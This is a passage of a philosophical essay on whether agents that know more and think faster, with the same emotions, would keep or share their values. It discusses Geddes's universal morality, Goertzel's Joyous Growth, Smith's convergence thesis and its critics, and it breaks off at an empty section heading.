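# Would a more knowledgeable, faster-thinking agent with the same emotions endorse the same values?

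## What the question asks and what it holds fixed

If a person or machine came to know far more and think far faster, but its emotional make-up stayed the same, would it still approve of the values it started with? And would two agents that went through this change end up valuing the same things?

The question comes from a debate in the 2000s on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, where the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and another member, Marc Geddes, disagreed over what morality a future AI would have. In *More musings*, Geddes (2004) held that every mind already contains the same universal morality and sees it more clearly as it becomes more intelligent, while Goertzel emphasized shared emotions and better knowledge. Philosophers had asked versions of the question about people long before this debate.

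### What stays the same

*Emotional structure* means an agent's standing dispositions to feel certain things in response to situations as it understands them. Because these feelings depend on the agent's understanding, they can change while its emotional structure stays the same. For example, a woman who pities anything in pain feels nothing when she steps on what she takes for a wet leaf, but winces when she learns it was a frog. The thought experiment holds fixed how the agent responds emotionally to a given picture of the world, while allowing its feelings to change, perhaps drastically, as it learns what is going on around it.

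The question assumes that the two agents have the same emotional structure. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that people largely do. According to *some thoughts on concepts of objective* (2010), a blog post on whether morality is objective, it was important to Hume that everyone has the same fundamental sympathies, and people are naturally unwilling to cause suffering. If that is right, any two humans already come close to meeting this condition, but an AI's designer can't assume that the AI and a human would.

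An agent holds something as a *final value* when it values that thing for its own sake, and as an *instrumental value* when it values the thing because it believes it will bring about something else it values. The essay *By Which It May Be Judged* offers a test, which is whether the thing would still be good if nothing further followed from it. Money fails this test, but relief from a toothache passes it for most people.

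Instrumental values depend on facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his proposal for what a superhuman AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) describes a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Once Fred learns this, he will want box B, but nobody would say that his values had changed, because he wanted the box with the diamond all along.

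To *endorse* a value is to approve of it on reflection, and a desire can motivate someone who does not endorse it. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not truly want Steve dead, partly because a Fred with less hatred would look back in horror.

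We can't use that reason here, because reducing Fred's hatred would change his emotional structure. In the fixed-emotions puzzle, Fred must stay disposed to hate Steve while he learns and thinks. The question is whether a Fred who knows everything and still hates Steve would side with the hatred or with the principle.

### Stability, convergence and correctness

People who argue about the values of smarter minds often treat three questions as one. The first is *stability*, or whether an agent that improves still endorses the values it held before. The second is *convergence*, or whether several agents come to endorse the same values as they improve. The third is *correctness*, or whether the values they reach are the right ones.

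Suppose two brothers believe that an insult to the family requires bloodshed. The example needs a right answer, so assume they are wrong. Both then learn a great deal and think for a long time.

- Both still believe in the feud at the end. Their values were stable and the brothers agree, and they are both wrong.
- Both give it up. They agree, and they are right, but neither brother's values were stable.
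- One keeps the belief and the other drops it. The one who keeps it was stable, the one who drops it is right, and they no longer agree.

Between them these endings cover every pairing, so a yes to any one of the questions does not settle either of the others.

Two agents with conflicting final values cannot converge if both are stable, because each keeps the values it started with. Anyone who hopes that knowledge will bring moral opponents together is therefore hoping that at least one of them is unstable. This is easy to miss, since people who design AI systems usually want stability. In an early essay on giving AI a morality, Goertzel rejected a scheme of Yudkowsky's because he thought the resulting values would probably not survive a series of drastic increases in intelligence. Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, later described "goal drift",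 where a system starts with one top-level goal, modifies its own code, and ends up with different goals through unintended side effects. Such drift is very different from changing one's mind for a reason, but both count as instability on the definition above, and it will sometimes matter which of them a writer means.

Agents can also converge on the same values without those values being correct. In *Re: Subjective Morality*, a mailing-list post, Badger guessed that highly evolved intelligences, including aliens, would have very similar moral systems because natural selection and the laws of social psychology would push them the same way. He did not think this supported an objective morality. That seems right, at least if selection explains the agreement, since the agreement would then have arisen whether or not objective moral facts existed.

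Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He supposed that superhuman minds tend to fall into one of a small number of end states, and that the one a given human would reach depends on the environment that human develops in. He was not at all comfortable with picking the end state that most humans would reach, averaged over all plausible environments, and would not accept the result as good just because the calculation produced it. He offered his account of end states only as a hypothesis, but his objection did not depend on its being true.

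Some philosophers would object that "right" simply means "what suitably improved agents would agree on", so any values those agents converged on would be correct by definition. But this is a theory about what "right" means, and it needs its own argument.

Others think there are no facts for values to get right. In *RE: Ethical theories*, an SL4 member who signed himself Rafal rejected "objective ethics" but still thought careful analysis could weed out ideals that cannot be achieved, such as giving unlimited resources to everyone who asks. On his view, the question of correctness no longer arises, but the questions of stability and convergence remain open. Goertzel (2004) had started the thread with *Ethical theories*, in which he looked for a position in between. He wanted to judge whole ethical systems by how they grow and change, much as the philosopher Imre Lakatos judged scientific research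 programmes, without requiring a good system to contain any particular rule.

### A model with three terms

A small model helps to keep track of what changes and what doesn't. Write an agent's value judgement as

J = f(E, B, R)

where E is the agent's emotional structure, B is its beliefs, and R is the amount of reasoning it has done. The puzzle holds E fixed and improves the other two.

Knowledge changes B, as when Fred learns where the diamond is, while speed changes R, but only because decisions have deadlines. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that could do what a human does, only faster. Given one day to decide, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person could take the same steps a person could take in a thousand days, or nearly three years.

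Yudkowsky's illustration is homelier. Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Give them another week to think and they would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. No news arrived during the week. (Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" cover thinking *smarter* as well, which is a bigger change. A cleverer mind might take steps that a slow one would never take in any amount of time, and a single number for R hides this.)

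Reasoning also produces beliefs, so B and R can overlap. The simplest way to separate them is to count whatever reaches the agent from outside as B, and whatever the agent does with it as R.

If f depends only on E, B and R, two agents with the same E, B and R must reach the same judgement. This doesn't prove that agents who learn more will converge, because two agents may each know vastly more than they did and still know different things. A more serious problem is that the model leaves out an agent's history, including the values it grew up with and the order in which it heard the arguments. Philosophers use the term *path dependence* when the result of reflection varies with the order in which an agent meets facts, arguments or experiences. The model would need a fourth term to allow for this.

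A fixed E also doesn't guarantee a stable J, because J can change whenever B or R does. The function gives what an agent *will* judge, but deciding whether it judges correctly requires a separate standard.

### The fish example

Ruth and Omar hate suffering equally. Ruth believes that fish feel pain, so she thinks angling is cruel. Omar believes that a hooked trout thrashes by reflex and feels nothing, and he goes fishing on Sundays. They differ only in B, since their E is the same and we can suppose that they have thought about it equally hard. Their quarrel about fishing still sounds like a moral one to anyone listening.

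Suppose good evidence emerges that fish feel pain, and Omar accepts it and stops fishing. Neither he nor Ruth has changed a final value. Omar was already against suffering, and he now values leaving fish alone as a means to reducing it. Ruth could just as well have learned that trout feel nothing and gone fishing with him on Sunday.

Omar might have changed his mind just by thinking more, without learning anything new. Perhaps he already accepts that an animal is in pain if it nurses a wound and gives up food to avoid a shock, and has read that trout do both, but has never connected the two ideas. With more time to think, he could conclude that trout feel pain.

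Whether fish feel pain may be a harder kind of fact to learn than where a diamond is. Two biologists could agree about everything in a fish's nerves and behavior and still disagree about whether it feels anything. In that case, "knowing more" has to include knowing whatever would settle the question, and it is not obvious what that is. The example works only if we assume that there is an answer and that Omar could learn it.

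Now suppose Omar agrees with Ruth about all the facts, including that the fish suffers and how much. He is unmoved by suffering, in fish or in anything else, and he keeps fishing. Ruth has no facts left to tell him, because the difference between them now lies in E.

She might still get him to stop by reporting him for fishing without a licence, or by refusing to speak to him until he gives it up. They would then agree about what Omar should do on Sunday, but his reason would be purely instrumental, and he would go back to fishing once the threat was gone. Thinking for longer will help only if Omar already cares about something that an argument could connect to the fish.

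Is this second Omar making a mistake? Geddes would have expected a clever enough Omar to see what was wrong. A follower of Hume would more likely say that Omar has no false belief to correct but lacks a sympathy that nearly everyone else has.

The second case cannot arise between agents with the same emotional structure, but it still matters because we can't assume that any two given agents share one. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on how intelligence relates to goals, argues that if humans can build AIs of human-level intelligence at all, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, so we can't presume that an AI is moral because it is very intelligent. The paper also points to scientists and mathematicians, the stock examples of clever people, whose morals "have been all over the map". This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the scientists could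 differ in their beliefs about the world as well as in what moves them, and a list of their opinions would not show which of these differences explains their moral disagreements.

### Idealised preferences and reflective equilibrium

An agent's *idealised preferences* are what it would want under specified better conditions, such as full information and sound reasoning. Fred's wish for box B is one of the simplest examples. Philosophers have built several theories on this idea. A *full-information account* defines a person's good as whatever that person would want with full information. An *ideal observer* is an imagined judge with full factual knowledge and complete impartiality, whose reactions are supposed to settle moral questions. *Extrapolated volition* is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had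 grown up farther together. The fixed-emotions puzzle keeps only the first two of these conditions, more knowledge and faster thinking.

All such theories raise the worry that the improved self may be unrecognizable to the present person. Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance*. It is short if the present person would readily agree after an explanation, medium if agreement would take a long education, and long if they would find the result incomprehensible. He thought it should be much easier for very distant selves to stop something than to order it. If they valued cheesecake for reasons no living person could understand, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but probably not filling our lives with more of them.

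*Reflective equilibrium*, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls, is the state a person reaches after adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. When the first Omar learns that fish feel pain, his belief that it is wrong to cause suffering for fun conflicts with his belief that his Sunday fishing is harmless. He may give up fishing, or he may decide that the principle was too broad and that only severe suffering counts. Either change would make his beliefs consistent, and which one he makes could depend on whether he talks first to Ruth or to his friends at the river.

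## The view that greater intelligence reveals one morality to every mind

If Geddes was right about universal morality, any two minds should come to agree as they get smarter. On this theory, whether an agent would keep its original values depends on how far they were from the truth.

### The hologram and the filter

Geddes compared moral understanding to a hologram. If you cut a hologram in half, each piece still shows the whole scene, only less sharply. In the same way, he thought, a less intelligent mind sees all of goodness, but in less detail than a brilliant mind does. He concluded that people can already say something about the morality of a superhuman AI, because its morality would be a sharper version of the one they know.

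He put the theory in a formula:

Universal Morality × Personal Morality = Mind

Geddes used the multiplication sign to mean two images laid on top of each other, not arithmetic. Universal Morality is the complete image of goodness, and it is identical in every mind. Personal Morality is a second image, made up of the arbitrary goals a mind has because of how it is built. In humans, it consists of the constraints and goals that evolution gave them. It works like a dirty filter over the first image, and it accounts for all the moral differences between minds.

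The hologram analogy suggests that greater intelligence alone would give an agent a clearer view of morality, even if it kept its evolved emotions. The formula suggests otherwise, because the blur comes from evolved goals, which Geddes thought people would have to adjust through self-discipline and changes to the biology of their minds. Evolved emotions presumably belong to the filter, so an agent that kept all of them would still have a blurred view, however well it could think. Two agents with the same emotions would have the same blur, so they might well agree with each other and both be wrong.

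Geddes could reply that self-discipline doesn't require new emotions. A mind that knew how its filter distorts things could correct for the distortion, as an astronomer corrects for a known flaw in a telescope. Philosophers make a similar point in *evolutionary debunking arguments*, which use the evolutionary origins of our values as a reason to distrust them. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains the idea with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection gave us our values without regard to moral truth, we seem to be in the same position.

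So a better-informed agent might stop endorsing some of its feelings while still having them. It might still not find Geddes's universal morality, just as learning about the pill doesn't tell you where baobabs grow. Some debunkers, such as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, as Dale and Saad report, argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence, which would help Geddes's case. Joyce thinks we can explain our moral values without appealing to moral truths, which would leave us no reason to think moral truths exist. All of these arguments are extremely controversial.

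Geddes's hologram analogy has another problem. Two blurry photographs can look alike even though one shows a spaniel and the other a rug. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that kindness is good, but they could have a rough idea of one morality or of several that differ in the details. We can't tell which until more intelligent minds work out those details, and by then Geddes's reassurance about superhuman AI would come too late.

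### Geddes's attempted proofs

The filter theory assumes that a universal morality exists. Geddes (2005) tried to prove this in *Geddes's final hurrah*, a farewell post to the mailing list.

He began by arguing that laws of cognition must determine how thoughts correspond to brain states, and he thought these laws must be the same for every sentient being. He added that cognition matters more than desire, since nobody could think about desires or act on them without it. He concluded that value judgments rest on an objective foundation.

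But laws of thought that hold for every mind also hold for cruel minds, just as the same laws of digestion hold for people who eat different things. We need cognition in order to value things, but that doesn't make it the foundation of value, since we need oxygen for that too. Geddes needs a further premise, that something in the laws of thought favors some final values over others, and he doesn't supply it here.

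An intelligent agent must combine its predictions with its values to decide what to do. Geddes next argued that orderly rules must govern this combination, and that such rules would amount to an objective morality.

Decision theorists do have a standard rule of this kind. An agent scores each action *a* by

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

which means that it takes each possible outcome *o*, multiplies the probability of that outcome given the action by how much it values the outcome, and adds up the results. Suppose a hiker is about to step onto a rotten bridge. If you shout, there is a 90% chance that he survives, and if you keep quiet, there is a 20% chance. A kind agent gives his survival a value of 1 and his death a value of 0, so shouting scores 0.9 and silence scores 0.2. A cruel agent swaps the two values, so shouting scores 0.1 and silence scores 0.8. They follow exactly the same rule,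 and only one of them shouts. Geddes would have to show that the rule also restricts U, and nothing in his argument does.

Geddes's argument from heuristics is more interesting. It starts from Wei Dai's definition of intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited computational resources. A mind with limited resources can't try everything, since a problem with ten steps and thirty options at each has about 590 trillion ways through it. It needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about which lines of thought are worth pursuing. Geddes pointed out that even mathematicians rely on a sense of what makes a proof elegant. He considered such heuristics value judgments. Harder problems need more of them, so he thought that past some level of intelligence, being smart and being moral would become hard to tell apart.

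Geddes is right that thinking requires some evaluation, but judging that a line of thought is promising is different from judging that an act is good. A chess player who thinks a move looks strong has made no moral judgment, and a poisoner planning a murder needs excellent heuristics. If harder problems require more judgments of this kind, a very intelligent mind will be very good at telling which ideas are promising. To reach a conclusion about morality, he must also assume that whatever guides a mind to the truth guides it to the good.

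Geddes (2008) later tried to provide it in *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, an imaginary dialogue in which a future AI corrects Yudkowsky. The AI says that beauty is the purpose of the universe, and that a mind can't reason without some built-in notion of beauty because it needs one to choose simple theories over complicated ones. The fictional Yudkowsky asks a good question: even if a stone tablet in the sky said "create beauty", why should anyone obey it? The AI answers that the universal values are "implicit in successful cognition". This doesn't answer the question, because a mind can prefer simple theories purely because they predict better, and could then use its predictions for something hideous.

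(Geddes also appealed to the free will theorem of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen, which says that if experimenters have some free will, so do elementary particles. "Free will" there means only that the past doesn't fix the response, and a particle with an unfixed response still doesn't want anything.)

### Smith and Parfit on rational agreement

Michael Smith, a philosopher now at Princeton, made a much more careful case for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). The problem in the title is that three plausible claims seem incompatible: moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts, moral judgments motivate people, and beliefs can't motivate anyone by themselves (Strandberg 2024, *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*).

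Smith's solution was that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. In the model J = f(E, B, R), this improves both B and R. Correct deliberation mostly means trying to make one's desires coherent and unified, much as in reflective equilibrium. Smith also required that the agent not be depressed or apathetic, but the puzzle holds emotions fixed, so it might not allow this change.

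On this account, morality is objective only if all fully rational agents want the same things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why agreement among actual people would not have been enough. If everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree, but they could easily have all wanted something else, and then the moral facts would have been different. So his claim covered every possible rational being, whatever it wanted to begin with. If he was right, any two fully rational agents would come to want the same things, whether they had the same emotions or none in common.

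Smith's main evidence for this view was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. People have resolved disputes that once looked hopeless by arguing about them, and he thought the best explanation was that they were converging on the same unobvious moral truths. He found support in the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, quotes a passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which Parfit says that belief in God held back moral reasoning and that non-religious ethics is still very young. Parfit thought we could not yet predict whether everyone would reach agreement in ethics, as they do in mathematics.

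Sobel thought that the historical evidence was weak, because people have also come to agree through force, trickery, bad logic and a shared upbringing. Smith would need cases where radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good arguments. Parfit's remark about religion further weakens Smith's evidence. If religious authority produced much of the moral agreement of the past, that agreement is little evidence of what people would agree on without it.

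Another question is how much rational agents would have to agree about, since they would presumably still like different flavors of ice cream. Smith's answer was that tastes are part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. Sobel admired this answer but didn't think it went far enough. Someone who opposes cruelty doesn't think that cruelty would be fine if he came to enjoy it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard calls a preference like this an *ideal* rather than a taste. Sobel argued that Smith's rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are ideals and then share all of them, including purely personal ones, such as wanting to dress fashionably even when one doesn't feel like it.

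It also isn't clear that a more systematic set of desires is more rational. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, describes someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He could make his desires more systematic by liking all berries and no citrus fruit, but it isn't clear what mistake he would be correcting. Smith mentions that Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), also criticized the idea that desires are subject to rational pressure to be systematic, but replies that Parfit showed at most that some desires are not.

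### The coherent Caligula

The hardest case for Smith is a person who wants other people to suffer and die as an end in itself. Philosophers call him the *ideally coherent Caligula*, after the Roman emperor. He has no false beliefs. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and their suffering is what he likes. All his other desires fit with this one.

Hubin saw no reason why facts and deliberation would bring someone like Caligula to agree with a person who wants others to flourish. He contrasted this with two people who care about their friends but not about strangers. When they try to make their desires more systematic, they find no relevant difference between friends and strangers, so they come to care about everyone. This happens because they already cared about some people, whereas Caligula would only become more consistently cruel.

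Hubin replied that if nobody is really like Caligula, this would be a lucky fact about human nature, and the resulting agreement would come from people's humanity rather than their rationality. That is a serious objection to Smith, who needed all possible agents to converge, but it leaves open whether two ordinary people with similar emotions would. Two Caligulas with the same emotional structure might also converge on valuing cruelty.

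Hubin doubted that even identical starting desires guarantee agreement. There may be two equally good ways to make the same desires coherent, just as different theories can fit the same observations. Some arbitrary feature of each agent's psychology would then determine which way that agent took. Holding emotional structure fixed would prevent this divergence only if that structure included all such features.

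Some moral realists, who think there are moral facts independent of what anyone wants, reply that Caligula has failed to notice something. Parfit described a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. This man seems irrational, though he has no false beliefs either. These realists argue that a mind that can work out the truths of mathematics should also be able to work out that suffering is bad, whichever day it falls on and whoever has it.

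The intuition about Tuesdays, though easy to share, helps the realist less than it seems to. If being rational includes caring about the right things, rational agents will agree about what to care about, but only by definition. If it means having true beliefs and consistent desires, both the Tuesday man and Caligula are rational. The comparison with mathematics doesn't solve this problem, since a false claim in arithmetic leads to contradictions and Caligula's outlook apparently doesn't.

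Smith originally argued instead that people's beliefs about what is desirable change as they reason, and that a coherent person's desires change along with those beliefs. Agents who reasoned well would thus come to share beliefs and then desires. He blamed the remaining disagreements on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal*, a paper about Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal, finds Smith's response to that example inadequate and points out that his theory requires unanimity, so one fully rational agent who disagreed would be enough to refute it.

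Smith now agrees that his original argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments carefully. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, while Shcanlon concludes that morality rests on principles people could agree to. Reflective equilibrium can't settle which of them is the ideal reasoner, because its result depends on the starting premises. Smith can't say that the better reasoner is the one with the true moral premises, because he was using the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there are moral truths.

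His new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Smith thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, much as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An agent whose desires are merely coherent is fragile, because its later self may want something else and undo its plans, and other agents may get in its way. Smith argues that ideal agents would be more robust if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to learn and to satisfy their desires, and all wanted to avoid interfering with anyone else's use of those abilities. He therefore counts these two desires as part of what makes an agent ideal. Every ideal agent has them, so ideal agents' desires converge somewhat, though less than he claimed in 1994. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) develops the approach into two moral principles that agents must weigh against each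 other.

Caligula fails Smith's test, but he might not mind. He can admit that other people may thwart him and respond by hiring more guards. To move him, Smith would have to show that the risk of failure gives him a reason to care about others for their own sake, but it seems to give him only a reason to be careful. Smith says he has not yet argued that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if it is, it doesn't follow that a real agent will acquire the two desires by learning more. Caligula could be brilliant and keep his current desires, and Smith would count him as a defective agent.

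### Knowing what is right and caring about it

If Caligula did learn that cruelty is wrong, would he stop? *Internalists* about moral judgment think that believing an act is wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. *Externalists* think that a person can believe it and not care. An externalist would say that the Omar who is unmoved by suffering could learn that fishing is wrong, much as he might learn that it is unfashionable, and keep fishing. An internalist would say that if he feels no pull to stop, he hasn't really come to believe it.

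Smith held a qualified kind of internalism, on which a person who believes that morality requires something of her is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Copp (1997) argues in *Belief, reason, and motivation* that Smith's defense of this claim fails. Smith's related argument, as Noordhof (1999) sets it out in *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, is that moral requirements apply to all rational agents, and we expect agents to do what morality requires, so being rational must be enough to justify that expectation. But "expect" is ambiguous. A teacher can expect homework from a pupil she is sure won't do it, and in that sense we can expect Caligula to act morally without implying anything about what would motivate him.

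In the fixed-emotions puzzle, this depends on whether anything in E responds to moral beliefs. A desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would respond. Philosophers call this wanting the good *de dicto*. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse contrast it with a desire to do some particular thing that happens to be right. If Alice helps the poor because she wants to do what is best, she would switch if she learned that something else was better, but if she does it because she wants to help the poor, she would carry on.

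If Alice has that desire, a moral discovery could overturn many of her other values without changing her emotional structure. She could read all of moral philosophy and keep the same values if she lacks it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people have much of this desire. They think people mostly have things they like and want more of.

### Whether future people would converge

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, whether or not moral realism is true, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, even under reasonably good conditions.

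If realism is true, they expect the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien. If externalism is also true, people could learn the correct view and ignore it, like the many people who believe they ought to give more to charity but don't. If internalism is true, people might avoid learning the correct view because they wouldn't want the motivation that comes with it. An agent that already knows everything relevant can't avoid learning it, so only the externalist version of this worry applies to the fixed-emotions puzzle.

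If realism is false, there is no correct view for people to converge on, and each person has to start reflecting from their own preferences. The Forethought essay gives the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians and want as much pleasure in the world as possible. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of minds produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that shared human preferences are far too weak to settle these questions, and compare agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

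They also doubt that present agreement is strong evidence of a single morality. Nearly everyone values health, but health is useful for almost any kind of life. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about people getting what they want can both support curing diseases. With much better technology, the first might aim for a state of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left in it, and the second might see little value in that. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Geddes expected moral views to converge as minds improve, but by this argument they could just as easily diverge.

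But their standard for agreement is very demanding. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who agreed on nearly everything could still count as failing to converge. Two agents could fall short of this standard and still agree, as Caligula would not, that torture is wrong and that fishing for fun is cruel.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three possibilities: that almost nobody converges on the same moral view, that humans converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, and that many humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second less plausible than people usually suppose. If the correct moral view is a narrow target, they argue, human nature can't guide everyone to it, so something about the world would have to. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good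 experience might incline a mind to believe it is good. Either could influence aliens as well as humans. Goertzel's reply to Geddes is closest to the second possibility, since he relied on shared emotions to make minds converge.

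## The view that shared emotions and better knowledge lead to shared values

Two minds could come to agree about morality even if there is no universal morality of the kind Geddes believed in. If they have the same emotional reactions and come to understand the world equally well, they may have nothing left to disagree about. An alien with different emotions might understand the world just as well but want something else.

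On this view, agreement about values depends on the agents having similar emotions, much as Hubin thought that any agreement among people would come from their humanity rather than their rationality. The view implies less about what a superhuman AI would value than Geddes's theory does, since an AI may not have human emotions. Goertzel's 2004 writings contain parts of the argument and some reasons to doubt that the agreement would be complete.

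### The argument in four steps

1. What an agent values on reflection depends only on its emotional structure and its beliefs.
2. The two agents have the same emotional structure.
3. As they learn more, their beliefs come to agree.
4. So as they learn more, they come to value the same things.

The first step in the model J = f(E, B, R) assumes that both agents have reasoned until more reasoning would change nothing. It also assumes that no fourth term, such as an agent's history, makes a difference. Critics of full-information accounts often deny this second assumption.

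If the agents' beliefs become identical, the conclusion follows. If their beliefs only become more similar, it might not. Ruth and Omar, who hate suffering equally, both think that an afternoon's fishing is wrong if the suffering they expect it to cause outweighs the fun. Suppose the afternoon causes 10 units of suffering if trout feel pain and gives Omar 4 units of fun either way. If *p* is the probability that trout feel pain, fishing is wrong when

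10*p* > 4

or when *p* is above 0.4. Ruth starts at 0.9 and Omar at 0.1. They read some studies, after which Ruth drops to 0.45 and Omar rises to 0.35. The gap between their beliefs has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.1, and they still disagree about fishing.

More evidence should eventually put Ruth and Omar on the same side of the line. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, an agent multiplies its odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose Ruth and Omar start again at odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 that trout feel pain, then learn something that is 100 times likelier if trout feel pain than if they don't. Ruth's odds become 900 to 1 and Omar's become 100 to 9. Omar is now about 92% sure that trout feel pain, so he stops fishing.

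This calculation works only if Omar thought there was some chance that trout feel pain, since no evidence can raise odds of zero. He and Ruth must also both see the evidence and agree about how strongly it supports the claim.

Another problem is that people with the same emotions and the same evidence can still want incompatible things. If Ana and Bea love their sons in exactly the same way, and the sons are competing for one scholarship, each mother will want her own son to win. They could agree about everything from the boys' grades to their need for the money. Arguably their beliefs still differ, because only Ana can truly think "Daniel is my son", but neither mother is mistaken, so learning won't remove the difference.

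The argument therefore works best for emotions that have the same object whoever feels them, such as a dislike of suffering wherever it occurs. When the object varies from agent to agent, they may come to agree on a general rule, such as "parents should look after their own children", and still compete when they follow it.

### Which values would survive

By the same argument, some values will be unstable. If a value depends on a false belief, an agent that learns the truth should give up that value. Suppose Ruth and Omar had both started out believing that fish feel nothing. They would have gone fishing together, and both would have stopped when they learned that this was false. They would have agreed with each other throughout, even though both changed their minds about fishing.

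How much an agent's values would change depends on how much they rest on factual mistakes. Someone whose morality comes mainly from false beliefs about gods, races or the causes of disease might keep very little of it, while someone who was mostly right about the facts might keep nearly all of theirs.

It can be hard to tell which values, including one's own, rest on mistakes. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a person's morality is a fixed list of the things he says are right and wrong. In his example, Bob may sincerely say that abortion is wrong and still be mistaken about what his own morality implies. If so, Sally can correct him without asking him to adopt her values.

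A false belief can also leave a feeling behind. Suppose a man grew up believing that left-handed people serve the devil. He no longer believes in the devil, but he still feels ashamed when his daughter picks up a pencil with her left hand. If his shame was only a response to the old belief, it should go away with the belief. If it has become a standing emotional disposition, he keeps it by stipulation and must decide whether to endorse it. Most people in his position would probably try to ignore the shame.

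### Goertzel's three levels of ethics

Two agents who agree about what is good may still disagree about what to do. In *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, Goertzel (2004) distinguished three levels of ethics and compared them to three levels of science.

| Level | In ethics | In science |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | "Don't kill people" | A particular theory |
| Systems | A set of rules, with procedures for making new ones | A research programme |
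| Abstract principles | What is desirable in the universe | What science is trying to achieve |

Goertzel's abstract principle for science was to create conjectures that have more empirical support than earlier ones. He took it from the philosopher Karl Popper, although Popper cared more about trying to refute theories than about supporting them. Goertzel thought that essentially all scientists accept this principle, even when they belong to rival research programmes or interpret it a little differently.

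Goertzel looked for an ethical principle that could serve the same purpose. Happiness alone seemed inadequate, because the ideal universe might then be a single mindless state of bliss. Another member of the list had suggested growth, meaning roughly the emergence of new and more complex patterns. He combined the two into the Principle of Joyous Growth, which calls for more positive experiences for sentient minds and more growth in the world as a whole.

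Goertzel believed that many ethical systems were compatible with this principle and that it wasn't always clear how to choose between them. He thought this was one of two things people might mean by "there is no absolute morality". The other is that you can't derive a moral rule, or anything else, without assuming something first.

It is easy to see how a single principle could support rival systems. In a longer essay that month, Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, pointed out that nobody can always maximize happiness and growth at once, so in practice one has to maximize a weighted average:

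V = *w*H + (1 − *w*)G

where H is happiness, G is growth and *w* is the weight on happiness. Suppose a quiet society scores 9 for happiness and 2 for growth, and a restless one scores 5 and 8. With *w* = 0.7, the quiet society wins by 6.9 to 5.9. With *w* = 0.3, the restless society wins by 7.1 to 4.1. Two people could accept Joyous Growth, agree on all four scores, and spend their lives campaigning against each other.

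The choice of weights could matter a great deal. Goertzel noted that humans are far from as happy as possible, so a universe governed by Joyous Growth would probably not include the human race for long. He therefore preferred a version that adds choice as a third value and lets beings choose unhappiness or stagnation. But choice is still weighed against the other two values, so when two beings want incompatible things, this version favors the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

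People can also agree on rules while disagreeing about principles. Goertzel expected some people to reject Joyous Growth in favor of a Principle of Human Stability, which would preserve the current human way of life as closely as possible. Supporters of the two principles could campaign together against nuclear war but would disagree about whether to build minds that might replace us.

Goertzel suggested tests for choosing between ethical systems. A good system should keep up with the best science, produce rules that the people living under them would freely choose, and lead to happiness and growth. He admitted that these tests make sense only to someone who already accepts Joyous Growth. A supporter of Human Stability would use different ones.

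Whether the agents' values would converge may therefore depend on the level. If two agents share an abstract principle, better knowledge should help them compare systems and rules, as evidence helps scientists compare theories. It won't help much if they disagree about the principle itself. The four-step argument implies that people with the same emotions and beliefs wouldn't disagree about principles either, but Goertzel doesn't say this. In his early essay on AI morality, he acknowledged that many people he respected had somewhat different values from his, and said he used "positive" to describe a force in the universe that accorded with his own values.

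### Where the first principles come from

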